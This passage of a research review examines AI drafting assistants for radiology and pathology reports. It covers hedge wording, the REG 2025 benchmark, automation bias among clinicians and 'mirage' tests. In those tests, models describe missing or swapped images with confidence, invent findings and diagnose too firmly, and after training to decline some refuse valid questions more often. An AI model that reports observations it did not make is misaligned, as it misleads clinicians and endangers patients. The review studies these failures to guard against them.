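| Suspicious for | Not asked | Not asked | 5.17 / 5.59 | Above 50%, up to 75% |
| Suggestive of | 69.8% | 17.7 | Not given | Above 25%, up to 50% |

A scale for phrases such as "suggestive of" would be hard to import from elsewhere. British pathologists' median reading of the phrase was about 70%, well above the range that Prieto and colleagues propose. A hospital that adopted the Prieto scale without printing it in the report could make its referrers too confident. Variation between individuals is a bigger problem, since British consultant pathologists put "in keeping with" anywhere from 25% to 100%. Galloway and Taiyeb estimate that they reached only about 4% of the UK's consultants, but a more representative sample could hardly eliminate that range.

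It is less clear whether pathologists and clinicians differ as groups. Prieto and colleagues found no significant difference. *Modifying phrases in surgical pathology reports* (Amin, DeLellis and Fava, 2021) found one between the 17 pathologists and 190 clinicians who rated 18 phrases at hospitals affiliated with Brown University. The studies used different phrases and hospitals, so both results may hold.

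Readers who give a phrase similar scores may still disagree on what to do. In Amman, the two groups' average scores for "suspicious for" were close, but almost half of the clinicians and none of the pathologists would have started treatment on that wording. With only seven pathologists, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most respondents would have treated a fungal infection when the report said that *Aspergillus* "cannot be excluded", but not a pancreatic cancer that it "cannot rule out". The two phrases mean the same thing, so the respondents were presumably weighing the risks of treatment. But each phrase appeared in only one scenario, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from that of the disease.

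None of these surveys included patients, who can now often read their own reports. CU Anschutz's *Research Shows Low Patient Comprehension of Terms* describes a survey in which patients struggled with common medical terms, even though most respondents were college-educated. This gives little reason to expect patients to understand "compatible with", though it isn't evidence about percentages.

The surveys also don't show how often the hedged diagnoses were correct. *Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms*, a veterinary study of lymph node samples from dogs and cats, argues that categories based on the measured likelihood of disease would be more meaningful than subjective terms. It notes that differing interpretations of these terms have affected serious decisions, including whether to euthanize an animal. Human medicine already has standard categories for some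 samples of loose cells, including those from the thyroid and salivary glands.

The short list of terms with printed percentages recommended for radiology would suit pathology too, although Galloway and Taiyeb warn that a pathologist doesn't see a probability under the microscope, so a number may be spuriously precise. They also describe adding "because" to a hedge to bring out the reasons for it. "The features very strongly favour glioblastoma because" leads naturally to the features that support this brain tumour, while "The diagnosis of glioblastoma is not entirely certain because" leads to other conditions that could look the same. An assistant that has to finish one of these sentences must put at least some observations next to its diagnosis, where a pathologist can check them.

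### The REG 2025 benchmark

The largest recent test of report-writing models in pathology contains hardly any description. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026) describe the REG 2025 challenge, for which they assembled 10,494 pairs of slide images and reports, covering seven organs, from five institutions in Korea, Japan, India, Turkey and Germany. Twenty-four teams trained models on about 8,500 pairs and submitted the reports their models generated for up to 2,000 new slides from the images alone.

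The organizers rewrote the original reports into a standard form: organ, procedure, tissue type and, where relevant, grade. For some cancers they added items such as tumour volume. They removed diagnoses based on clinical context, which is sensible when a model sees only the image. But the reference reports have no separate microscopic description either, so the benchmark can't score description apart from diagnosis. The ranking score is

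$$\text{score}=0.15\,(\mathrm{ROUGE}+\mathrm{BLEU})+0.4\,\mathrm{KEY}+0.3\,\mathrm{EMB}$$

ROUGE and BLEU measure shared wording, KEY measures shared clinical keywords, and EMB estimates similarity of meaning. The winning team, ICGI, scored 0.84 overall. A model that writes "adenocarcinoma" because it detected abnormal glands scores the same as one that writes it because the diagnosis is common in that organ. Distinguishing the two models requires tests that alter or remove the image.

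In one prostate biopsy, the score barely penalised a sixteenfold error in tumour volume. The reference gave a volume of 5%. Three models found the cancer and graded it correctly but gave the volume as 80%, and they still scored about 0.975. Models that found the cancer but got the grade wrong scored about 0.73, and four models that reported no tumour scored about 0.4. The score does follow the severity of the errors, as Lee and colleagues point out.

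The models also made firm diagnoses too readily. They often changed atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth in the breast ducts, to ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer. They also changed "non-small cell carcinoma, favor adenosquamous carcinoma" to a definite adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. The training data may have encouraged this, because the organizers excluded diagnostically equivocal cases. Together with technical exclusions, this reduced the collection by 15.4%. Excluding equivocal cases is a reasonable way to get reliable labels, but it gives a model few examples of when to stop short of a diagnosis.

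Some errors occurred because models had to infer the organ, which the laboratory already knows. For one biopsy of the cervix, the reference was "Adenocarcinoma, favor colorectal primary". Most models recognized the colorectal appearance but wrote that the specimen came from the colon or rectum. Another model, which chose the organ before the diagnosis, called a breast lymphoma "prostate lymphoma". An assistant used in practice should copy the organ from the specimen label.

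Lee and colleagues favour models that work through separate items over ones that write a report in one pass. The top three teams divided the reports into categories such as organ and diagnosis. REG_Path went further by asking a model one question per item and putting the answers into a template. Lee and colleagues credit this approach with fewer invented statements, but REG_Path came twelfth and was among the teams that missed the prostate tumour.

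### Reading a slide in patches

A whole-slide image is far too large for most models to process at once. Tissue 15 mm square, scanned at the 20× magnification used in REG 2025 (about 0.5 micrometres per pixel), gives an image of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels, or about 13,700 patches of 256 by 256 pixels. A tumour half a millimetre across would cover roughly 16 of these patches. If a system sampled 1,000 patches at random, it would miss all 16 about 30% of the time.

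Real systems use less crude methods to select patches, or process all the tissue and combine the results. The REG 2025 results don't show that patch selection caused the missed prostate tumour. Of two teams that selected patches by visual features, MedInsight-ViseurAI found the cancer and PathoMozhi missed it. Across the challenge, Lee and colleagues found no significant differences in performance due to image preparation alone.

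Combining patches can lose information too. A common method, which ICGI used, gives each patch *k* a weight $a_k$ and adds up the patch vectors $h_k$ to get one vector for the slide:

$$z=\sum_k a_k h_k,\qquad \sum_k a_k=1$$

Suppose a slide has 100 patches and the model gives each tumour patch 100 times the weight of a normal one. With 5 tumour patches, the tumour gets 500/595, or 84%, of the weight. With 80, it gets 8,000/8,020, or 99.8%. The weighting helps the model detect a small cancer, but it also makes small and large cancers harder to tell apart. This may partly explain why ICGI reported a tumour volume of 90% for another prostate biopsy whose reference value was 50%. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the error to language models' tendency to write what sounds plausible. In either case, a separate program that measures the tumour's share of the tissue would be a better source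 for the number.

Patches also make it hard to see how tissue is arranged. A patch may show tumour cells beside muscle without showing whether they have broken through the layer above it. The assistant should therefore show the reviewer a wider view as well as the patch when it makes a statement about invasion. When it reports a negative finding such as "no tumour present", the review screen should show which parts of the slide the system processed, so that the pathologist can start with the parts it didn't.

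## Presenting the assistant's uncertainty to clinicians

A review screen can show a pathologist which parts of a slide the system processed, or show a radiologist how confident the assistant is in each claim. Such displays are useful only if they lead clinicians to accept more of the assistant's correct statements or reject more of its wrong ones. Experiments with clinicians give mixed results, and the displays they like best do not always help them.

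### How far wrong advice misleads experts

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over one's own judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

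Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the inexperienced, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced, so experience gave only limited protection. These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

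*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a real AI product. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with AI support. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. But on healthy patients whom the AI wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

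AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false abnormality when reading alone. Surprisingly, only two did so when they read with AI support, even though the AI had put three marks on the image. The marks' low suspicion scores (35%, 35% and 10%) may have reassured the readers. Everyone read with AI in the second round, however, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

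Wrong advice affects observations as well as conclusions. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. One common measure of how far people move towards advice is

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

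A pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. AI support improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

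Labelling a draft "AI-generated" probably won't protect readers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it carried an AI label. The paper reports that wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy under either label. The label is still useful because it shows who is responsible for the text.

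### Probabilities

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output as one way to reduce automation bias, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. The best evidence on this comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023), in which 227 professional radiologists read chest radiographs with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The study measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists.

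The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its probabilities shrank the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The average combines two opposite effects. The probabilities helped when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability and hurt when it gave a mid-range one. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there.

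Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources. In simplified form,

$$\text{final log-odds}=\text{own log-odds}+b\,\log(\text{LR})$$

Here LR, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence full weight has *b* = 1. The estimates showed that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

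The faint patch described earlier shows why the second mistake matters. The patch multiplied the odds of a real opacity by four, raising the probability from 10% to 31%. Suppose an AI responds to the same patch, and its output alone would also multiply the odds by four. A radiologist who has already taken the patch into account learns nothing new from the output and should stay at 31%. One who multiplies by four again reaches 64%. If that radiologist also gives the AI only half weight (*b* = 0.5), the result is 47%, because the two mistakes partly cancel.

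A review screen should still show what each probability is based on, but this may not be enough to prevent double counting. Agarwal and colleagues told their participants that the AI used only the image and showed them 50 examples of its output, but the participants double counted anyway.

Their main results also concern two broad categories, airspace opacity and abnormality of the heart or central chest. Both are closer to observations than to diagnoses, so the results don't show how radiologists would use a probability for pneumonia. None of the experiments described here compared a single score for a whole report with one score per claim. Separate scores show which claim is in doubt, but a report with twelve claims would have twelve scores, and a busy radiologist might ignore them.

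### Hedged answers

Most experiments on hedged language-model answers involve the general public. In *I’m Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people who were not recruited as clinicians to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In two of the groups with AI, half the answers were hedged, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

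People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The hedges appeared at random on both correct and wrong answers, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers to doubt. The benefit seems to have come from people being more careful in general.

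This is awkward for drafted reports because medical hedges are nearly always impersonal. "Possibly pneumonia", for example, resembles the weaker form. A review screen could say "The assistant is unsure whether this is pneumonia" and remove the sentence before the report is signed. But the effect may not carry over to radiologists, because they already use a professional vocabulary of doubt and disagree about what its words mean.

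In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied heavily on language-model answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. A draft that just says "Pneumonia" may therefore be as persuasive to a clinician as one that says "Definitely pneumonia". On average, 47% of the confident answers from the models they tested were wrong, but those models are now old, so the error rate is less useful than the finding about readers.

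Readers can also be overconfident when the model is not. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The researchers call the difference a "calibration gap" (UC Irvine, 2025). If a model is 60% confident and its readers are 80% confident, the gap is 20 percentage points, and the developer can't close it by improving the model's internal probabilities. In the study, longer explanations made people overestimate accuracy more, while wording that matched the model's confidence reduced the gap.

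Showing sources may be a better use of space than adding explanations. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found, in an experiment with 308 people, that explanations made participants rely more on both correct and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or whose explanations contained inconsistencies. This supports labeling each claim with its source, such as "current image" or "referral", although checking a claim against a radiograph is quite different from checking it against a web page.

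### Marked regions and written explanations

A box around an opacity makes a claim easier to check, but it can also make the claim look already checked. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest radiographs with a simulated assistant. They opened each image before seeing the assistant's advice, which they could then accept, edit or reject. Some physicians saw a box around the relevant region, while others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis from another patient.

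| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was correct. The small difference for wrong advice could be due to chance. But physicians with boxes agreed with the assistant faster, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests they checked it less.

The advice was correct in about 75% of readings, and physicians with boxes made the correct diagnosis in about 76%, so they would have done almost as well by copying the assistant every time. In one case, the patient had a right pneumothorax. When the advice was correct, 153 of 158 physicians got the diagnosis right, but when the advice was right lower lobe pneumonia, only 15 of 57 did. Looking at the image first evidently did little to protect physicians from wrong advice, at least when they didn't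 have to write down an answer before seeing the advice.

The assistant also displayed a confidence between 65% and 94%. When its advice was correct, the boxes helped radiologists only if the stated confidence was low, and helped other physicians only if it was high. This pattern is hard to interpret because the boxes were also more precise at high confidence. The experimenters chose the confidence at random, so it couldn't help anyone distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. A well-calibrated score might work better.

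Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, also tested written explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had training in chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a heat map of the regions that influenced the AI, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

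Participants' overall accuracy was similar in all four conditions. When the AI's advice was wrong, however, their accuracy with a written explanation alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with a heat map alone and 7.3 points lower than with both. Participants still preferred the written explanations and thought the AI with heat maps was less accurate, although the AI was equally accurate in every condition.

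Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Combining text with a heat map worked best when the explanation was good and the advice right, or when both were poor, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone. But when the advice was wrong and the written explanation was relatively accurate, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

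The main danger in showing observations as support for a conclusion is that an accurate observation can make a wrong conclusion more convincing. Suppose a patient with a collapsed lung base has a patchy opacity, and the assistant describes and outlines it perfectly but concludes "pneumonia". A reader who finds the opacity where the assistant said it was may trust the diagnosis, even though the description fits collapse equally well.

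*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports that one type of AI explanation helped radiologists verify individual lesions on the scans, but not the logic that led from those lesions to a cancer stage.

Clinicians' trust is a poor measure of whether a way of presenting uncertainty works. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* describes a survey in which 70% of physicians in pathology or neuropathology said that explanations with highlighted regions increased their trust, but greater trust helps only if the AI is right. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that, of 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse.

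### Silence below a threshold

An assistant that mentions only findings above a certain score produces a shorter draft, but readers may be reassured when it mentions nothing. The product that Taib and colleagues tested marked regions only if they scored at least 10 out of 100, and readers' sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers it missed. At those rates, a typical reader would find five or six of the 14 missed cancers instead of ten.

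The loss matters less if the AI misses few cancers. Suppose it marks 90% of them, and the absence of a mark reduces readers' sensitivity on the other 10% by the same 32 points. The overall loss is then 0.10 × 32 = 3.2 points. The AI's marks must raise sensitivity on the cancers it finds by at least 3.2 / 0.90 = 3.6 points to offset this. That is plausible, but the balance would be much worse for a rare finding that the AI usually misses.

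A lower threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but it would also add marks, and AuntMinnie reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. A lower threshold would presumably produce more false marks too.

Low AI scores can be useful when readers see them. Technology Networks' *AI support improves accuracy in breast cancer screening* describes a study at Radboud University Medical Center in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, while cameras tracked their eyes. With AI support, the radiologists spent more time looking at areas with lesions. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* says cancer detection accuracy improved, but DOTmed reports no measurable change in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Low scores seemed to let the radiologists move faster through normal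 cases, and high scores prompted them to look more closely.

When a drafting assistant reports nothing about an area, it should state why. "No finding above the display threshold" and "not assessed" mean different things, and neither means "normal". If the assistant is unsure about an area, it could withhold its probability and ask the radiologist to read the area first. This would avoid showing the middling probabilities that worsened the performance of radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, without implying that the area is clear.

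### Observations before conclusions

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether readers benefit from seeing the findings behind a diagnosis. The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

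Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a ranked list of diagnoses. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time with the ranked list, 25% to 31% with the diagnosis alone, and 30% with the reasoning. The list may have made radiologists feel that the right answer had to be on it.

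These results seem to contradict those of Kayser and colleagues, who found that written explanations increased reliance on wrong advice. The participants differ, and radiologists are better placed than medical students to spot a bad argument. But the advantage of reasoning is also less certain than it looks, because the reasoning group received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis and 65% when judged by the first item on its list. In the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, reasoning gave no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's help made the most difference. When they adjusted statistically for the correctness of the advice, the results still favoured reasoning.

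The experiment also did not test presenting observations before conclusions. The published example of step-by-step reasoning gives the diagnosis first and then the evidence, with the history and the imaging mixed together. The radiologists had a case description that included what the scans showed, such as a mass behind the eye and many masses in the liver, so they could check the argument against the text without checking it against the image.

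*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes a stricter order, in which software drafts the impression from findings that a radiologist has confirmed or that are linked to evidence. The screen would also show whether each piece of text came from a measurement, an earlier report, an AI model or the radiologist. The paper describes this design but doesn't report a trial of it. The design would keep a rejected opacity from supporting a diagnosis, but a confirmed opacity could still make a wrong diagnosis seem more plausible.

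We found no study in radiology or pathology that tested labels separating observations from conclusions. The 2022 experiment came close. Physicians received AI findings and impressions and rated their confidence in each, but the experimenters didn't vary whether the advice separated findings from impressions. Tests of drafting tools such as AIRead have instead measured missed findings and speed.

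Until someone runs such a trial, developers have to choose defaults from indirect evidence:

| Choice | Evidence for | Evidence against | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or numbers | First-person hedges made the public more accurate (Kim and colleagues) | Probabilities gave radiologists no average gain (Agarwal and colleagues) | A word in the draft, with its number and basis on the review screen |
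| One score or one per claim | One score is quicker to read, but nobody has compared the two | A single score hides which claim is in doubt | One per claim |
| Marked region | Physicians did better with correct advice (2022 experiment) | They also agreed faster with wrong advice | Mark the observation, never the diagnosis |
| Silence below a threshold | Fewer marks go with shorter reading times | Readers missed more of the cancers that the AI missed (Taib and colleagues) | State what the assistant searched for and what it did not assess |
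| Observations first | Reasoning improved radiologists' accuracy (Spitzer and colleagues) | A good explanation can sell a wrong diagnosis (Kayser and colleagues) | Ask the reader to confirm observations before showing the conclusion, and test whether this helps |

### A trial of the labels

The trial should separate two questions that designers often combine: whether labels help, and whether delaying the conclusion helps. Radiologists would be split at random into four groups. All would see the same claims in the same words, with these differences:

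| | Conclusion visible at once | Conclusion hidden until the reader accepts or corrects each observation |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Each claim labelled "observation", "conclusion" or "context" | Group 3 | Group 4 |

A fifth group would write reports without a draft. Without this group, the trial could show that one kind of draft is less harmful than another, but not that either is better than no draft.

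Each radiologist would review 60 chest radiograph drafts, of which 40 would be correct. Ten would contain a false observation, such as a skin fold described as an opacity. The other ten would describe a real opacity correctly but draw the wrong conclusion, such as "pneumonia" in a patient whose lung base has collapsed after surgery. Some radiologists should see each image with a correct draft and others with a wrong one, so that the difficulty of the image isn't mistaken for an effect of the draft's errors. A CT scan from the same day would show whether the observations are correct, and the patient's later course would show whether the conclusions are.

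The main outcome is the share of planted errors that remain in the signed report, counted separately for observations and conclusions. The researchers should also count correct statements that radiologists wrongly change, since a display that makes people doubt everything would otherwise score well. Reading time also matters, because 60 drafts would take about 2.8 hours at the average of 2.79 minutes per patient in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

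Suppose radiologists catch 50% of one type of error without labels, and the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. The usual formula gives the number of readings needed on each side of the comparison:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.6\times0.4)}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx 384$$

Because readings by the same person tend to be alike, the study needs more of them. With ten readings per radiologist and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 557 readings, or 56 radiologists, on each side. Groups 1 and 2 form one side of the label comparison and groups 3 and 4 the other, so each group needs 28 radiologists. Another 28 reading unaided bring the total to 140, fewer than Agarwal and colleagues recruited. Differences between images would raise the total somewhat, as would testing whether the labels work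 better when the conclusion is delayed.

One in three drafts would contain a planted error, which is probably more than radiologists would see in practice. Those who notice the high error rate may become more careful, so the trial could underestimate automation bias.

Labels could also backfire if a radiologist reads "observation" as "verified" and checks the image less, while examining anything marked "conclusion" more closely. The trial would then show more corrected diagnoses but also more skin-fold errors left uncorrected. In that case, a developer should try a label such as "confirm on image" before giving up on separating observations from conclusions.

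## Testing whether statements reported as seen depend on the image

A statement is wrongly labeled "observation" if the assistant would have written it about a different image, even if the statement is true. A reviewer can't tell this from the draft. According to *Mirage Probes* (2026), the output alone doesn't reveal whether an answer depends on the image the model received, so the researchers compared each answer with the one the model gave without the image. Developers can extend this comparison by changing one input at a time and recording which statements change.

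### How an assistant can report an opacity it did not detect

In the invented case, "patchy right lower lung opacity" may come from the image, but the assistant could also produce the same words from other information. A prompt such as "Where is the opacity?" implies that there is one. The assistant could also infer an opacity because they are common on chest radiographs and more likely in a patient with a fever and cough. Reporting habits matter most for stock negatives such as "no pneumothorax".

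Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show why ordinary training does little to prevent this. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the correct answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average training loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

Here *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and *I* is the information that the image adds once the model has the question. Suppose 98% of reports say "no pneumothorax". A model that always assigns the phrase a probability of 0.98 has an average loss of 0.14 bits, which is the most that reading the image perfectly could remove. For a finding present in half the images, reading the image could reduce the loss by a full bit. Training therefore rewards a model much less for using the image to detect a pneumothorax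 than to detect the more common finding, although missing a pneumothorax can be dangerous.

Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns what to do with one.

### Descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories, including medical images, and didn't mention that anything was missing. One was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 judged the responses, counting an answer as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt.

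All the frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time on average. The rate rose when the models were told to base their statements on the visual evidence, reaching 90% to 100% for most of them.

Some of the answers separated observations from conclusions, as a good report does, so this format is not evidence that a model observed anything. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote separate findings and impression sections and listed "No visible pneumothorax" among the findings. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing pathology slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each listed microscopic features to support its answer.

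Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. This figure includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how much the models could infer from the text. For example, a model that scores 70% on yes-or-no questions with the images would keep about 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random without them.

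The researchers also trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had trained on questions from the benchmark and the radiologists presumably hadn't, so this was not a fair comparison of skill at reading radiographs. But guessing can't explain the model's score, so it must have inferred many of the answers from the wording of the questions and answer options.

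On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess than when the image was left out without comment. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently in the two cases, though they did not identify the mechanism. A developer who tells the assistant that the image is missing will therefore underestimate what it can produce without one.

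One remedy is to discard every benchmark question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. In three benchmarks, this left only 23% to 26% of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, worse than guessing among five options. The filter probably exaggerates the fall, because it keeps the questions on which the text leads models to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues recommend the filtered scores only for comparing the models used to make the filter.

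### Retests on later models

Developers have since replaced the models tested in *Mirage*. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. They paired each question in turn with its own image, an unrelated image from the same field, an image from a different field, and a black image. They report mirages as a share of all four kinds of input, so the highest possible rate is 75%. The table converts their figures to shares of the three invalid kinds of input.

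| Model | Invalid images it answered without expressing doubt | Invalid images it accepted when asked to classify the image as well as answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |

The figures in the first column are probably too high, because the judge checked only for expressions of doubt and so counted an answer as a mirage even if it correctly described the wrong image. Still, the problem clearly persists in models newer than those in the original study. The figures in the second column are more encouraging. They suggest that these models can often recognize a mismatch if the prompt asks them to check for one.

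Mismatched images are harder to detect among chest radiographs. Miah and colleagues also built a detector that measures how well an image matches a question. On ReXVQA, it did no better than chance at telling the right chest radiograph from another patient's. This isn't surprising, because a question such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" makes sense for any chest radiograph.

Training can reduce the problem, but it can also make a model refuse more questions about valid images. Ahmed and colleagues added blank and wrong images to the training data, with refusal as the correct response. In 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate after training averaged 0.4% on blank images but 24.4% on wrong images from the same field. That model also refused about 15% of questions with valid images, up from 3%.

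When this model was instead trained only on questions with the correct images, its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%. A developer who adapts a general model to radiology should therefore repeat the tests afterwards, because the adaptation may have made the model rely less on the image.

### Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's

Removing the image shows what a model can write without one, but not whether it uses an image when it has one. In June, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested whether models use the image by asking 2,548 yes-or-no questions (*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, 2026). Most were about whether a finding was present, and the rest were about whether a sentence from a report described the radiograph.

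Each of the 1,852 questions about findings was asked again with another patient's radiograph. In a same-label swap, the correct answer stays the same. In an opposite-label swap, the correct answer reverses, so a model that was right before should change its answer.

| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed by a same-label swap | Correct answers changed by an opposite-label swap |
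|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "Yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. The text-only model, which received no radiographs, outscored both.

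The top three systems use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers after an image swap made those answers wrong. They may have kept some of these because they misread the new radiograph, not because they relied on the text. The same-label swaps show how often answers change when they shouldn't. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the difference between the two columns is 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7 percentage points. This difference would be 0 for a model that ignores the image and 100 for one that reads every radiograph correctly.

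The mix of questions can hide whether a model relies on the image. The text-only model scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered "Yes". For the 1,976 questions that require the image, Lotfinia and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "Yes" cases and on "No" cases, so any constant answer scores 50%. On this measure, Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4% and the text-only model scored 53.0%.

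They also covered the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the top three systems' correct answers. Covering an equal area elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position, changed 9.6% to 15.3%. For lung opacity, the finding in the invented case, covering the marked region changed at most 4% of correct answers.

These figures are low partly because of how the test works. Two radiologists who read 100 of the covered images changed only 13% and 38% of their correct answers, since a finding may extend beyond the marked rectangle or leave signs elsewhere. Developers therefore can't expect an assistant to change every answer when a region is covered.

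Confidence scores didn't help identify the answers that depended on the region. Qwen3-VL-32B's confidence averaged 82% for correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 94% for those that stayed the same. A review screen that shows "opacity, 94%" therefore doesn't assure the radiologist that the answer is based on the right part of the image.

The study is a limited guide to drafting products because it used yes-or-no questions instead of full reports, included no closed commercial models, and shrank the radiographs to 224 by 224 pixels, which may have erased faint findings. But a hospital could repeat the swaps on a product whose internal workings it can't inspect, because they need only the model's answers.

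### Text that contradicts the image

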